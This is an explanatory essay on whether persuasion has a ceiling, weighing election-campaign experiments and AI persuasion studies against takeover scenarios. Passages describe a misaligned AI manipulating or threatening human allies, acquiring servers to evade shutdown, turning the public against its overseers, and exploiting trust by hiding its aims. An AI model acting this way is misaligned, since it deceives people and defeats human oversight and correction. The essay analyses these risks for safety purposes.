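# Does persuasion have a ceiling? Campaign research, AI scaling curves and the persuasion route to AI takeover

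## What would a ceiling on persuasion be, and why would it matter for an AI takeover?

Persuasion is the attempt to change what people believe, want or do by communicating with them. Political scientists have studied it for decades in election campaigns, advertising and the news media. More recently, researchers have run similar experiments with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Both bodies of research bear on whether an AI system could gain power mainly by changing people's minds. Some skeptics think persuasion has a ceiling, a level of influence that no persuader can pass, however intelligent.

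The question matters most for a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. In a takeover, such a system would gain lasting control over a state, or over all of humanity, against people's will. People might agree to many of the steps along the way and discover only later that they could not reverse them.

### How an AI without a body could gain power

A language model runs on servers that a company owns and can switch off. It can write, speak and run code, but it cannot sign a lease, carry a weapon or stop an engineer from cutting the power. People can do those things for it. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes how AI systems might win human allies through manipulation, deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment later. The allies would rent servers and buy property where the systems could run safe from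 shutdown, and the authorities would have trouble noticing the danger because humans would officially own the property. From that base, the systems would earn money, recruit more people and develop weapons. They might also threaten political leaders or the heads of AI companies into cooperating.

Besides winning recruits, as in Karnofsky's scenario, an AI could use mass persuasion, which means changing the views or behaviour of a large part of a population. An AI that millions of people consult might swing elections, build support for giving AI systems more authority, or turn the public against anyone who wants to shut it down. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, counts persuasive AI among the classic risk scenarios, as a threat both to elections and to human control over AI. The number of copies that could run at once adds to the worry. Karnofsky estimates that the computing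 power needed to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, which is more than the number of canvassers any political party has ever had.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed social manipulation among the "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of that part of the book, an AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and steer people towards the actions it wanted. Bostrom counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation.

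Current writers usually set a lower bar than Bostrom does. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, ranks persuaders in four tiers: the median human, the median professional, the best humans, and "genuinely superhuman" persuaders, who are meaningfully better than the best humans in several important respects. An AI could reach the top tier and still fall far short of Bostrom's standard. Linch also defines persuasion broadly, to include deception, building relationships, capturing attention and inventing new ideologies or religions. A test in which a chatbot argues about one policy for ten minutes covers only a small part of this definition.

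Prominent people in the industry expect AI to become very persuasive, though the two X posts quoted here offer no evidence. On 25 October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He added that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes" but did not say what they would be (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). On 19 October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that many people would "get one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences" and that he might be one of them. In video games, to one-shot an opponent is to beat it with a single blow. Musk did not define the term or explicitly say that he meant AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences*).

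In October 2025, Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen that he worried about AI models that "accidentally take over the world" (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025). In this scenario, the whole world talks to one model, which keeps learning from the world and subtly convinces everyone of something without intending to. Cowen answered that, as a professor, he found people "pretty hard to persuade".

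### The ceiling argument

Cowen's remark is the everyday form of an argument that research on persuasion appears to support. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. Election campaigns barely change how people vote.
2. The persuasiveness of AI systems grows only with the logarithm of their scale, so that each tenfold increase in a model's size adds the same small amount of effect.
3. So no persuader, however capable, will ever move a population far.
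4. A takeover by persuasion requires moving a population far.

If all four hold, no AI could take over by persuasion, though one might still gain power by hacking, getting rich or developing weapons.

Premises 3 and 4 lead to the conclusion only if "far" means the same amount in both. Even a shift of two voters in a hundred can decide a close election, so anyone who defends the argument has to say how large a shift a takeover would need. Premise 4 is also disputable because an AI might need only a few well-placed people.

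The weakest step is from premises 1 and 2 to premise 3. Premise 1 covers human campaigners and premise 2 covers the models researchers have tested so far, but premise 3 covers every possible persuader. A logarithmic curve also has no maximum, since it keeps rising at an ever slower rate.

Different writers defend different parts of the argument. *Don't Panic Yet*, a 2025 essay by the researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, relies on something like premise 1. It reviews research on campaigns and advertising and concludes that fears about AI in elections are overblown. The essay is about elections in democracies and does not discuss takeover.

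*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, comes closest to premise 3. They argue that some tasks contain so much unavoidable randomness that extra ability stops helping, and that in persuasion humans are already "essentially near that limit". They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The prediction allows for an AI that is much better than any human at changing opinions that people lose nothing by changing.

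Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why a ceiling would be good news. They write that AI systems will be much easier to control if they never become meaningfully more capable than people who work with AI, especially if the concern about superhuman persuasion proves unfounded. One safeguard they recommend is monitoring, which lets people step in when a system behaves unexpectedly. Monitoring would do little if the system could talk those people out of stepping in.

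### How researchers measure persuasion

The evidence for premises 1 and 2 comes largely from randomised experiments. To see how these work, suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can raise support for a proposed tram line in a town of 2,000 adults. They randomly assign 1,000 of the adults to talk to a chatbot that argues for the tram. The other 1,000, the control group, spend the same time talking to a chatbot about cooking. Afterwards everyone rates their agreement with building the tram from 0 to 100. The average is 54 in the first group and 50 in the control group, so the persuasive effect is 4 points.

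The control group is needed because opinions also change for reasons other than the chatbot. If both groups had averaged 47 a week earlier and a traffic jam had then raised support across the town, a researcher who looked only at the people who discussed the tram would see a rise of 7 points and credit the chatbot with all of it. Random assignment is needed because people who choose to talk about trams may well like them already, so comparing volunteers with everyone else would mix up the chatbot's influence with the volunteers' existing views. When chance alone assigns people to two large groups, the groups will be very similar at the start.

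Researchers also measure persuasion by counting people. If 52% of the tram group and 48% of the control group would vote for the tram, the effect is 4 percentage points, or 40 people in every 1,000. An average on the 0–100 scale is harder to interpret, because it doesn't show how the change is spread across people. An effect of 4 points could mean that everybody moved by 4, or that one person in ten moved by 40 and nobody else moved. Researchers may ask the same question again a month later. If the gap between the groups has fallen to 1 point by then, three-quarters of the effect has decayed.

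So far this is a survey experiment, because the researchers recruited the participants and made sure each of them had the conversation. A field experiment would test the chatbot in people's ordinary surroundings. The tram campaign might pick 1,000 residents at random, text them an invitation to chat, and leave the other 1,000 alone. If only 50 accept and the chat moves each of them by 4 points, the average among all 1,000 invited residents rises by just 0.2 points. The chatbot is as convincing as before, but the field experiment measures what the campaign achieved in the town, where most people never chatted, while the survey experiment measured how people respond once they listen.

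The listeners may also differ between the two settings. Tadepalli argues that experiments make persuasion unusually easy, because participants have volunteered their attention, probably do not hold their views very strongly, and treat the AI as a trusted source by default.

People can also change their attitudes without changing their behaviour. Moving a slider from 50 to 54 takes little effort, whereas voting takes a trip to the polling station and supporting a tram may mean paying higher local taxes. Narayanan and Kapoor make this objection to one well-known set of tests of AI persuasion. Some of the tests only asked participants whether they believed a claim after talking to the AI. Others asked for a small sacrifice, such as giving up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do of their own accord. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that results from such tests do not necessarily show whether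 an AI could persuade anyone to do something dangerous.

### Four kinds of limit

The word "ceiling" can refer to at least four different limits, and the tram campaign could run into any of them.

A *hard ceiling* is a maximum effect that no persuader could exceed. If 300 of the town's 2,000 adults would oppose the tram whatever anyone told them, no campaign could raise support above 85%.

With *diminishing returns*, each further unit of input adds less than the one before. The campaign might win 20 supporters by spending $1,000, 40 by spending $10,000 and 60 by spending $100,000. Support becomes very expensive, but more money always buys more of it. Writers often call this a ceiling too. Bocconi's *Persuasion Scale*, a university news article about an experiment with language models of many sizes, says that models may be "hitting the ceiling" of what a single political message can do. But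 it describes a curve of diminishing returns, and it says the limits may shift once models hold conversations or tailor their arguments to each person.

An *exposure limit* depends on how many people will pay attention to a persuader. In the field experiment, 950 of the 1,000 invited residents never opened the chat, so the quality of the chatbot's arguments made no difference to them. Simon and Altay consider attention the main bottleneck for AI-generated misinformation in elections, because voters have limited time and every message competes with entertainment and other messages.

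The last is a *limit set by opponents* who answer back. A motorists' association could send its own chatbot to the same residents and move them 4 points the other way. *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a friend of the author arguing for this kind of limit. The friend said that a society can't be hacked from one minute to the next as software can, because people notice strange events, adapt and push back. The author replied that some dictators had overcome this kind of resistance.

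Evidence for one of these limits is not evidence for another. A field experiment may find a tiny average effect because hardly anyone listened, in which case the result reveals little about how far a listener would move. Survey experiments guarantee attention and usually leave out any opponent, so a large effect in one does not show that a real campaign would find an audience or survive a counter-campaign. Tests on larger and larger models can show that returns to size are shrinking, but they cannot establish a maximum for models that nobody has built yet.

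The limits also differ in what it would take to lift them. If people seek out the persuader, as in Altman's scenario of a whole world talking to one model, the exposure limit matters much less. Opponents are a reliable check only while they have comparable means of persuasion, and Karnofsky doubts that a balance of power between rival AI systems would protect anyone if those systems coordinated against humans. If increasing a model's size brings shrinking returns, developers can still improve it in other ways, such as training it specifically to persuade. Of the four limits, only a hard ceiling would stop every persuader under all conditions, which is what premise 3 claims. Anyone who bases the argument on one of the others has to show that that limit would still hold against AI systems much more capable and much more widely used than those researchers have tested.

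## How much do election campaigns change votes?

The idea that campaigns change few votes goes back to a study of the 1940 American presidential election. Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet repeatedly interviewed voters in Erie County, Ohio, during the race and found that the campaign mostly strengthened existing preferences, and that few voters switched sides. In 1960 the communication researcher Joseph Klapper argued that mass communication in general rarely causes large changes of opinion. Political scientists call this view minimal effects.

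Most later reviews of the research rejected the view that campaigns have minimal effects on votes. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) argued that this rejection was premature, because most of the evidence for it came from studies without random assignment, from primary elections (in which a party's voters choose its candidate), or from surveys conducted long before election day.

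Critics of the early studies had also objected, reasonably, that if both sides advertise, their effects could each be large but cancel out, leaving the totals unchanged. Experiments that randomise individual voters avoid this problem because an opponent does not know which voters are in the treatment group and so cannot target them in response. By the 2010s, enough campaigns had let researchers run such experiments for Kalla and Broockman to combine the results.

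### Contact in the last two months

Kalla and Broockman gathered every public study they could find that credibly measured how American campaigns affect people's choice of candidate, whether through mail, phone calls, doorstep visits, leaflets, television or online advertisements. They combined 40 field experiments in a meta-analysis, an average that gives more weight to more precise studies. Where possible, they estimated the effect on voters the campaign reached, not everyone on its contact list, so a small effect in the canvassing studies does not simply mean that people didn't answer the door.

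In general elections, where a Democrat usually faces a Republican, contact within two months of election day raised support for the campaign's candidate by an average of 0.13 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that campaign contact persuades about one voter in 800, and they think the studies could support at most one in 175. Experiments that used precinct vote counts instead of surveys found an average effect of −0.02 points, so the result does not depend on survey answers.

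The average is less informative about face-to-face persuasion than it looks, because most of its precision comes from a single large mail experiment, which found an effect of 0.01 points. The eight earlier studies of personal contact near an election had an average effect of −2 points with a standard error of 1.7, which is compatible with a modest benefit or a sizable backlash. The lack of precise evidence on personal contact was an important gap, since turnout researchers have found that personal visits usually work better than letters.

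To fill this gap, Kalla and Broockman ran nine studies, seven of them randomized, in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, the community affiliate of the AFL-CIO labor federation. Working America first recruited voters by mail for online surveys on many subjects, so that the voters would not connect the questions with a later visit. Canvassers then visited these voters. At some doors they asked which issue mattered most to the voter and explained the candidates' records on it, and at others they delivered an unrelated placebo message. The researchers compared only people who had come to the door, and surveyed them again afterwards.

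In the four experiments with results from the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the estimated effect of canvassing on support for the candidates was about −0.25 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly two points. When Kalla and Broockman combined all the new and old studies of personal contact near an election, the average effect was 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66, which they describe as no substantive effect. An effect at the upper end would still mean one extra supporter for every 60 people contacted, which could matter in a very close race if a campaign reached most of the electorate.

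Poor canvassing is unlikely to explain why the organisation could rarely get voters to change sides late in a partisan race. In the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, its visits raised support for its candidate by about 11 percentage points when measured a week later. In North Carolina in 2016, its canvassers raised turnout by nearly two points, 43% more than earlier research on doorstep turnout drives would predict.

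### Early persuasion and its decay

Kalla and Broockman found two circumstances in which campaigns persuaded people in general elections. One was when campaigns contacted people long before election day and a survey measured the effect immediately afterward. The average effect in these studies was 2.13 points, although the interval just includes zero (−0.20 to 4.45). Without one experiment that found little or no effect across seven kinds of advertising, the average rises to 3.16 points and the interval excludes zero.

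These gains did not last. The best-known demonstration comes from Texas, where Alan Gerber, James Gimpel, Donald Green and Daron Shaw persuaded Governor Rick Perry's 2006 re-election campaign to randomise its advertising. J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by a research network that promotes randomised trials, describes the design. In January, ten months before the general election, the campaign ran television ads for three weeks. The researchers randomly chose the starting week and the amount of airtime for each of 18 media markets, the areas that local stations serve. Every day, interviewers asked a new random sample of voters whom they supported, without mentioning the ads.

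Washington Monthly (2012) quotes the researchers' estimate that television advertising had an effect of 4.73 percentage points of vote share per 1,000 gross ratings points in the week the spots aired. That is enough advertising for the average viewer to see a spot about ten times. A week later, the effect of the same advertising was −0.17 points, or practically nothing. Radio advertisements had no significant effect at any time.

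J-PAL calculates that the heaviest television schedule in Texas cost about $3 million a week, and that a five-point shift in an electorate of 14 million would mean 700,000 people, at less than $5 each. But Perry would have kept little of that gain a week or two later. Seth Hill, James Lo, Lynn Vavreck and John Zaller found similarly short-lived effects in the 2000 presidential campaign.

A campaign could try to avoid decay by saving its persuasion for the end. Kalla and Broockman found four relevant studies, two of them their own, with discouraging results. The figures below are effects on support for the candidate, in percentage points.

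| Race and method | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Contact close to the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| State legislature, mail | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Texas governor 2006, television | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Ohio Senate 2016, canvassing | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Washington state legislature 2015, canvassing | 5.8 | 1.9 | not measured |

All four early effects are statistically significant, but none of the later estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero. In Ohio, for example, canvassing in late August won over about six voters in a hundred. That gain had vanished by election day, and similar visits in the last weeks did not produce a new one. The estimate for those later visits is weaker than the others because it comes from a comparison without random assignment. Still, the pattern is the same for mail, television and conversation. A survey experiment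 in a quiet political season can therefore overstate the effect the same message would have in a campaign's final weeks.

### Finding the people who can change their minds

The other circumstance was when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and a campaign spent unusually heavily on finding persuadable voters. Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, Todd Rogers and David Nickerson worked with an abortion-rights group that surveyed voters and picked out those who shared its views. Many of them did not realise that the Republican senator was not consistently on their side. The group mailed them a correction, and support for his opponent rose by 3.9 percentage points.

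Early in the 2016 campaign, Working America ran experiments to find persuadable voters. It tested its messages on a broad group, looked for kinds of people who responded well, and sent its later canvassers to them. In North Carolina, canvassers left flyers attacking the Republican governor over a law that restricted which bathrooms transgender people could use. This seemed to make Black voters more likely to support his Democratic opponent and white voters less likely to. Working America had not predicted this split, and it took many white voters off its canvassing list.

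*What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, a 2017 briefing for campaigners by Kalla and Broockman, reports that targeting guided by the experiments gained more votes than targeting by polls, experience and intuition. The gain was 5.6 additional votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race and 9.3 in another state's Senate race. Kalla and Broockman are more cautious in their research paper. Across the presidential and Senate races in Ohio and North Carolina, the follow-up studies found that the retargeted canvassing had an average effect of about one percentage point, which is not distinguishable from zero. Only the Ohio presidential race showed a clear gain, of 2.75 points. Neither follow-up study used random assignment, and Kalla and Broockman warn that all the late exceptions could be flukes.

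If the exceptions are real, they matter for the ceiling argument. Kalla and Broockman consider such cases rare because most voters never answer surveys, large experiments are expensive, and few candidates are so out of step with their voters. A persuader that already knew what voters believed would face the first two obstacles less often, but better information would not remove the third, which depends on the candidates.

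### How much advertisements differ

The North Carolina flyers raise the possibility that advertisements in general have small average effects because only a few work very well, or because they win some people while repelling others. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested this during the 2016 presidential race. In each of 29 weeks between March and election day, they showed current campaign advertisements to some members of a nationally representative sample and a car insurance advertisement to others, then gave both groups a short survey. In total, they tested 49 advertisements in 59 experiments on 34,000 people.

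The average advertisement moved opinion of the candidate by 0.049 points in the intended direction on a five-point favourability scale, or a little over one point on a scale from 0 to 100. Voting intention moved by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The effects were about the same for Democrats, Republicans and independents, for people inside and outside battleground states, and for attack and positive advertisements.

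Even the most successful advertisement in any single week raised favourability by only 0.43 points on the five-point scale, according to *Errata*, a later note that corrects eight mistakes in the paper without changing its conclusions. Some of that effect is probably luck, because each weekly test was small and imprecise. Coppock and colleagues estimate that the true effects on favourability have a standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) of 0.07 scale points. For voting intention, they estimate it at two percentage points, almost three times the average effect. Their data are therefore consistent with some advertisements being clearly better than the rest, but the evidence that advertisements differ at all in their effect on votes is inconclusive.

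Campaigns' own advertising tests give more precise evidence. The technology company Swayable measures how viewers respond to advertisements before campaigns pay to air them. Researchers obtained all its tests from 2018 and 2020, covering 146 experiments and 617 videos that supported Democratic candidates or attacked Republicans. Because the set was complete, neither the researchers nor the campaigns could select only the successful tests. Viewers rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate, and the researchers converted the ratings to a 0–100 scale.

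In races below the presidential level, the average advertisement moved these answers by 2.3 points in 2018 and 1.2 points in 2020. In the 2020 presidential race it moved them by 0.8 points, close to the 2016 result. The standard deviations of the true effects were 1.5, 0.5 and 0.3 points respectively, so advertisements were often 50% more effective than average, or 50% less.

Nobody has found features that reliably make an advertisement more persuasive. The researchers rated the videos for tone, emotion, messenger, use of facts and pushiness, but these features explained very little. Traits associated with success in 2018 were often not associated with it in 2020. Campaigns can still identify good advertisements by testing them, and the researchers' simulations suggest that a campaign should spend more than a tenth of its media budget on tests. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck were more sceptical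 about the value of tailoring advertisements to particular audiences. The two conclusions are compatible because an improvement of half a point is negligible for one viewer but could decide a close election if millions watch.

Both sets were survey experiments that measured opinions immediately, so the effects in a real campaign would probably be smaller and would fade. On the other hand, each experiment added only one or two advertisements to the many that participants had already seen, so none measured the effect of a whole advertising campaign.

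### When small effects add up

Political scientists used the results of more than 4,500 American races from 2000 to 2018 to measure what happened when one party aired more television advertisements than the other in the last two months of the campaign. They compared all counties and also compared neighbouring counties in different media markets, which can see very different amounts of political advertising just because of where the market boundary runs.

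Airing advertisements 100 more times than an opponent gained a presidential candidate about 0.02 percentage points of the vote. The gain was 0.04 to 0.06 points in Senate races, 0.06 to 0.09 in races for governor, and about 0.35 in races for state treasurer. Voters know much less about candidates for lower offices, so they have more to learn from advertisements. In one set of national surveys, between 20% and 40% of respondents could not rate the Senate or House candidates, while nearly everyone could rate the presidential candidates.

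Each advertisement gains few votes, but campaigns air thousands of them. Going from an extreme disadvantage in airtime to an extreme advantage would change the presidential vote by about half a percentage point and the vote for governor by about 1.35 points. At roughly $365 a vote, an extra $10 million in one state would yield some 27,000 votes, more than the winning margin in Michigan, Wisconsin and three other states in 2016. The researchers saw little sign of diminishing returns except at very high volumes. But candidates seldom have a large advertising advantage, because their opponents usually match their spending.

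Gordon and Hartmann (2013) studied the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections and also found that television advertising could change who won. They estimate that with no advertising and everything else the same, three states would have gone to the other party in 2000, an election close enough for a few states to decide. The advertisements in these studies were not randomly assigned, so the results depend more on assumptions than those of the Texas experiment do. The county comparison does pass one useful check, since future advertising does not appear to affect current results.

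This evidence conflicts less than it seems to with Kalla and Broockman's estimate that campaign contact has an average effect of zero. They had few television experiments to work with, and their confidence interval easily contains effects as small as those in the county data. They also say that many effects, each too small for a field experiment to detect, could together change the outcome of some elections.

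Campaigns also do better when no party label guides the voter. On ballot measures, where citizens vote directly on a policy such as a new tax, campaign contact moved the vote by an average of 3.23 percentage points (interval 1.44 to 5.03). In primaries the average was 4.51 points (interval −1.40 to 10.42). Kalla and Broockman call both results clear, but the interval for primaries includes zero, so the meta-analysis alone does not establish an effect there. The 11-point gain in Philadelphia gives some support for one.

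### Conversations with lasting effects

The zero may be due to poor campaigning. In *Hear This*, a Guardian column, Monbiot (2026) accepts that conventional persuasion fails but argues that this is evidence of poor campaign methods and is not evidence about voters. Monbiot's remedy is "Radical Listening". The best evidence that the methods are to blame comes from a very different kind of canvassing experiment, which Kalla and Broockman themselves ran in Miami.

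Local officials had passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination, and activists feared a backlash. In 2015 the activists sent 56 canvassers to talk with voters at their doors for about ten minutes each. The canvassers asked people to explain their views, and then to describe a time when others had judged them for being different. They encouraged each voter to relate that memory to what transgender people go through. A control group had a conversation about recycling.

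Among the 501 people who came to the door, the conversations raised warmth towards transgender people by about 10 points on a 0–100 "feeling thermometer". According to the researchers, this is more than the improvement in Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012. The difference persisted in every follow-up survey, the last of them three months later. Canvassers who were not transgender succeeded too, and both Democrats and Republicans became more accepting.

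The effect on political opinions took longer to appear. Three days and three weeks after the visits, the two groups supported the law equally. Once the survey included a definition of "transgender", the people who had talked about prejudice were 0.36 points more supportive on a seven-point scale. The researchers then showed everyone a television advertisement that attacked such laws. It lowered support in both groups but did not change the gap between them. By the three-month survey, the advertisement's effect had faded but most of the gap remained, so some kinds of persuasion last longer than others.

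The result needed confirmation, partly because the journal Science had retracted an earlier paper, by other authors, on same-sex marriage canvassing by one of the organisations involved. *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) reported three more field experiments. *Listen for a change* (2025) tried to separate the effects of storytelling and listening. Trained canvassers held ten-minute video conversations about unauthorised immigration with 1,485 Americans. The experiment randomised whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, independently, whether the canvasser practised attentive, non-judgmental listening.

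The story reduced prejudice and changed policy attitudes, and these effects lasted at least five weeks. Good listening made people like the canvasser more and think harder about the subject, but the story was just as effective without it. This weakens the case for Monbiot's remedy, at least if the aim is to change minds in one conversation. It also suggests the method is easier to scale, since stories are easier to supply than skilled listeners.

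Neither experiment measured votes for a candidate. The Miami experiment also shows that even a very effective message can be limited by how many people it reaches. The researchers invited 68,378 registered voters to the first survey, but 1,825 completed it, and only 501 of those later came to the door. A political campaign would not need the survey, but it would still need people to open the door and talk to a stranger for ten minutes.

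### Whose persuasion the experiments measured

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, mostly from contests between the two main parties, and most of Kalla and Broockman's original data come from 2016. Their experiments usually measured the effect of one extra visit, letter or advertisement. They did not test what happens when candidates change their positions or win better news coverage, and they did not rule out that better messages could have larger effects.

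The premise that campaigns barely change how people vote is therefore well supported for brief, ordinary contact near the end of an American general election. It is much weaker for ballot measures, obscure offices and attitudes towards social groups. In all these experiments, humans wrote the messages, and most people received them once or for a few weeks at most. No campaign could talk privately and at length with each voter every day until the election, adjusting its arguments to what that voter had said before.

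## Why are campaign effects small, and do one-sided media have larger ones?

Researchers have proposed four main causes of small campaign effects: party loyalty and firm opinions, inattention, distrust of people who want something, and rival messages that cancel out. Not all of these would hold back an AI. It would meet the same resistance as campaigns do if human minds resist persuasion in general, but it would have an easier time if voters ignore campaigns because two well-funded parties have already told them all they could want to know, and the AI had no such opponent.

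### Party loyalty and firm opinions

By the last weeks of a general election, most voters have known for years which party they prefer, and they can infer most of what they want to know about a candidate from the candidate's party, so one more argument changes little. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why. Suppose voters hear evidence that is twice as likely to turn up if a claim is true as if it is false. A voter who gave the claim a 50% chance should now give it 67%, while a voter who gave it 5% should go up to only about 10%.

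People generally seem to be persuaded less when they already know more about the subject. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2010), a review of field studies on consumers, voters, donors and investors, describes the launch of a new yogurt brand. For households that had never bought it, one more television advertisement a week had the same effect as a 10-cent price cut. For households that had already tried it, the effect was a fifth as large and not distinguishable from zero. Similarly, after the Iran-Contra affair, a scandal over secret arms sales, politically aware Americans changed their view of President Ronald Reagan less than others did, partly because they already knew more about his record.

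Firm opinions are a property of the listener, so an AI would face them too. They increase the evidence needed to change someone's mind, but they don't set a maximum on persuasion. Seven independent pieces of evidence as strong as the one above would take the doubtful voter from 5% to 87%. The evidence must be independent because seven advertisements that repeat one argument count for little more than one. A careful listener also discounts evidence that a persuader has selected. A more capable persuader could find more independent arguments, and an unscrupulous one could invent evidence the listener can't check.

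Party loyalty has less influence on some questions, such as ballot measures, than on elections between candidates. Most people, for example, have no long-held party view on whether an AI system should run their power grid. They might form one if the parties took opposite sides, and an AI campaigning for the job would then face the same loyalties that candidates do.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

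The most obvious reason a campaign can fail is that people don't pay attention to it. In his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, the political scientist John Zaller included inattention in a model of how people form political opinions.

A person first has to receive a message, which means noticing it and understanding it. People who follow politics closely receive far more messages than people who don't. The person then accepts or rejects the message. Zaller assumed that people reject messages that conflict with their values or their party, but only if they know enough to see the conflict. Someone who doesn't know which party supports a bill cannot oppose it out of party loyalty. When an interviewer asks for an opinion, the person rarely has a fixed answer. The answer depends on which accepted messages come to mind, and recent ones come to mind most easily.

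The chance that a message changes someone's view is therefore the chance of receiving it multiplied by the chance of accepting it once received. Political knowledge makes receiving more likely and accepting less likely, so the people most open to change are often those who know a moderate amount. These made-up numbers show the pattern:

| Political knowledge | Receive the message | Accept it, if received | Change their view |
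|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Middling | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| High | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |

The model also suggests why the effect of the Texas television advertisements vanished within a week. By then, other messages came to mind first.

An AI assistant could make reception much more likely, because people open a chatbot of their own accord and it can explain a subject at whatever level they understand. If this raised reception in the least informed group from 10% to 90% and left acceptance at 60%, the share who changed their view would rise from 6% to 54%. The true gain would probably be smaller, because people who understand a message may also see its flaws. Still, the average effect of a message can be low even when many people would have agreed with it if they had listened. Most people give only a small part of their attention to politics, so a persuader that reached them through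 their work, hobbies or health worries would have much more of it to use.

### Distrust of interested sources

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much harder to fool than most writers on propaganda assume. If listening to others had usually harmed the listener, he reasons, humans would have evolved to stop listening. Since they communicate constantly, they must have ways of telling useful messages from harmful ones, which Mercier calls open vigilance. People compare a message with what they already believe, judge the reasons for it, and consider whether the speaker is well informed and shares their interests. When they can't make these checks, they tend to reject the message. False beliefs do spread, but in Mercier's view many of them spread because people rarely act on them and so lose little by holding them.

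On this account, persuasion is hard in election campaigns because every voter knows what a candidate wants. The evidence on newspaper endorsements fits this explanation. During the 2000 presidential campaign, the Denver Post surprised its readers by endorsing the Democrat, Al Gore, and according to DellaVigna and Gentzkow this won over about 6.5% of the readers who did not already support him. The New York Times's endorsement of Gore surprised nobody and won over about 2%. Readers seem to have given less weight to an endorsement they expected.

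People are less careful when a source's interest is harder to see. Some stock analysts work for banks that also sell services to the companies they rate, and these analysts recommend buying so often that a rational investor should more or less ignore them. Large institutional investors do, but small investors follow their advice. By contrast, most American newspapers between 1868 and 1928 openly supported a party, and they had no significant effect on the parties' shares of the vote. DellaVigna and Gentzkow suggest that voters may filter out bias when a newspaper declares it but not when a news outlet claims to be objective.

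Vigilance would therefore restrain an AI that openly campaigned for more power much more than one that hid its aims. An assistant that had given someone good advice on taxes, code and medical questions for years would pass Mercier's tests of a trustworthy source, because it would have a record of competence and no conflict of interest that the user knew of. The user would still check its claims against existing beliefs, but could not discount them for a hidden motive.

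### The effect of one more leaflet

Opposing campaigns can also hide each other's influence. Randomising individual voters only partly solves this problem, because voters in both the treatment and control groups have already received everything else the two sides sent. Kalla and Broockman's experiments therefore measured the marginal effect of one more contact. The total effect, which is the difference between a full campaign and no campaign, can be far larger.

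Suppose that 1,000 residents of a town can vote on a tram line. The first leaflet in favour wins over 50 of them, and each later one wins over half as many as the one before. A motorists' association sends leaflets against the tram, which work equally well in the other direction. After six leaflets from each side, each side has won over about 98 people, and support is the same as if nobody had campaigned. A researcher then sends a seventh leaflet in favour to a random half of the town. It raises support in that half by 0.08 percentage points, which is too small for an experiment of this size to detect. But if the motorists' association had sent no leaflets, the first six in favour would have raised support by almost ten points.

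The example depends on both matched opponents and diminishing returns. If every leaflet won 50 people regardless of how many had come before, the seventh would still win 50, even though the two sides' totals cancelled out. The example also doesn't prove that real campaigns have a large total effect, because researchers would find the same near-zero effect for the seventh leaflet if the first had won nobody. To tell these possibilities apart, they would need a party that agreed to stay silent for an entire election.

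The nearest substitute is a place where one side dominated a channel of communication, or where a new media outlet reached some towns but not others. Most of the early research studied American presidential elections, which rarely offer such an imbalance.

### Measuring persuasion among people who get the message

To compare such cases, economists use the persuasion rate. It estimates the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and were not already doing what it asks. DellaVigna and Gentzkow define it as

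f = 100 × (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

Here yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups that do what the persuader wants, such as voting for a party or buying a product, and eT and eC are the shares of each group that received the message. The share that would have acted without any message is y0, so 1 − y0 is the share left to persuade.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the example of a mailing that raises turnout by just one percentage point. If 10% of the treatment group received it, and 80% of the recipients would have voted anyway, the mailing could have changed the behaviour of at most two people in a hundred. It changed one, so the persuasion rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%.

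The persuasion rate separates how many people a message reaches from how well it works on them, so it is useful for judging how much limited exposure reduces an effect. A free subscription to the Washington Post raised support for the Democratic candidate for governor of Virginia in 2005 by 11.2 percentage points in a survey of about 1,000 people. The arrival of Fox News, a conservative television channel, raised the Republican vote by 0.4 points in the towns that received it. The Post's effect is 28 times larger, but almost everyone assigned a subscription got the newspaper, while few people in the Fox towns watched the channel. The persuasion rates are much closer, at about 20% and 12%.

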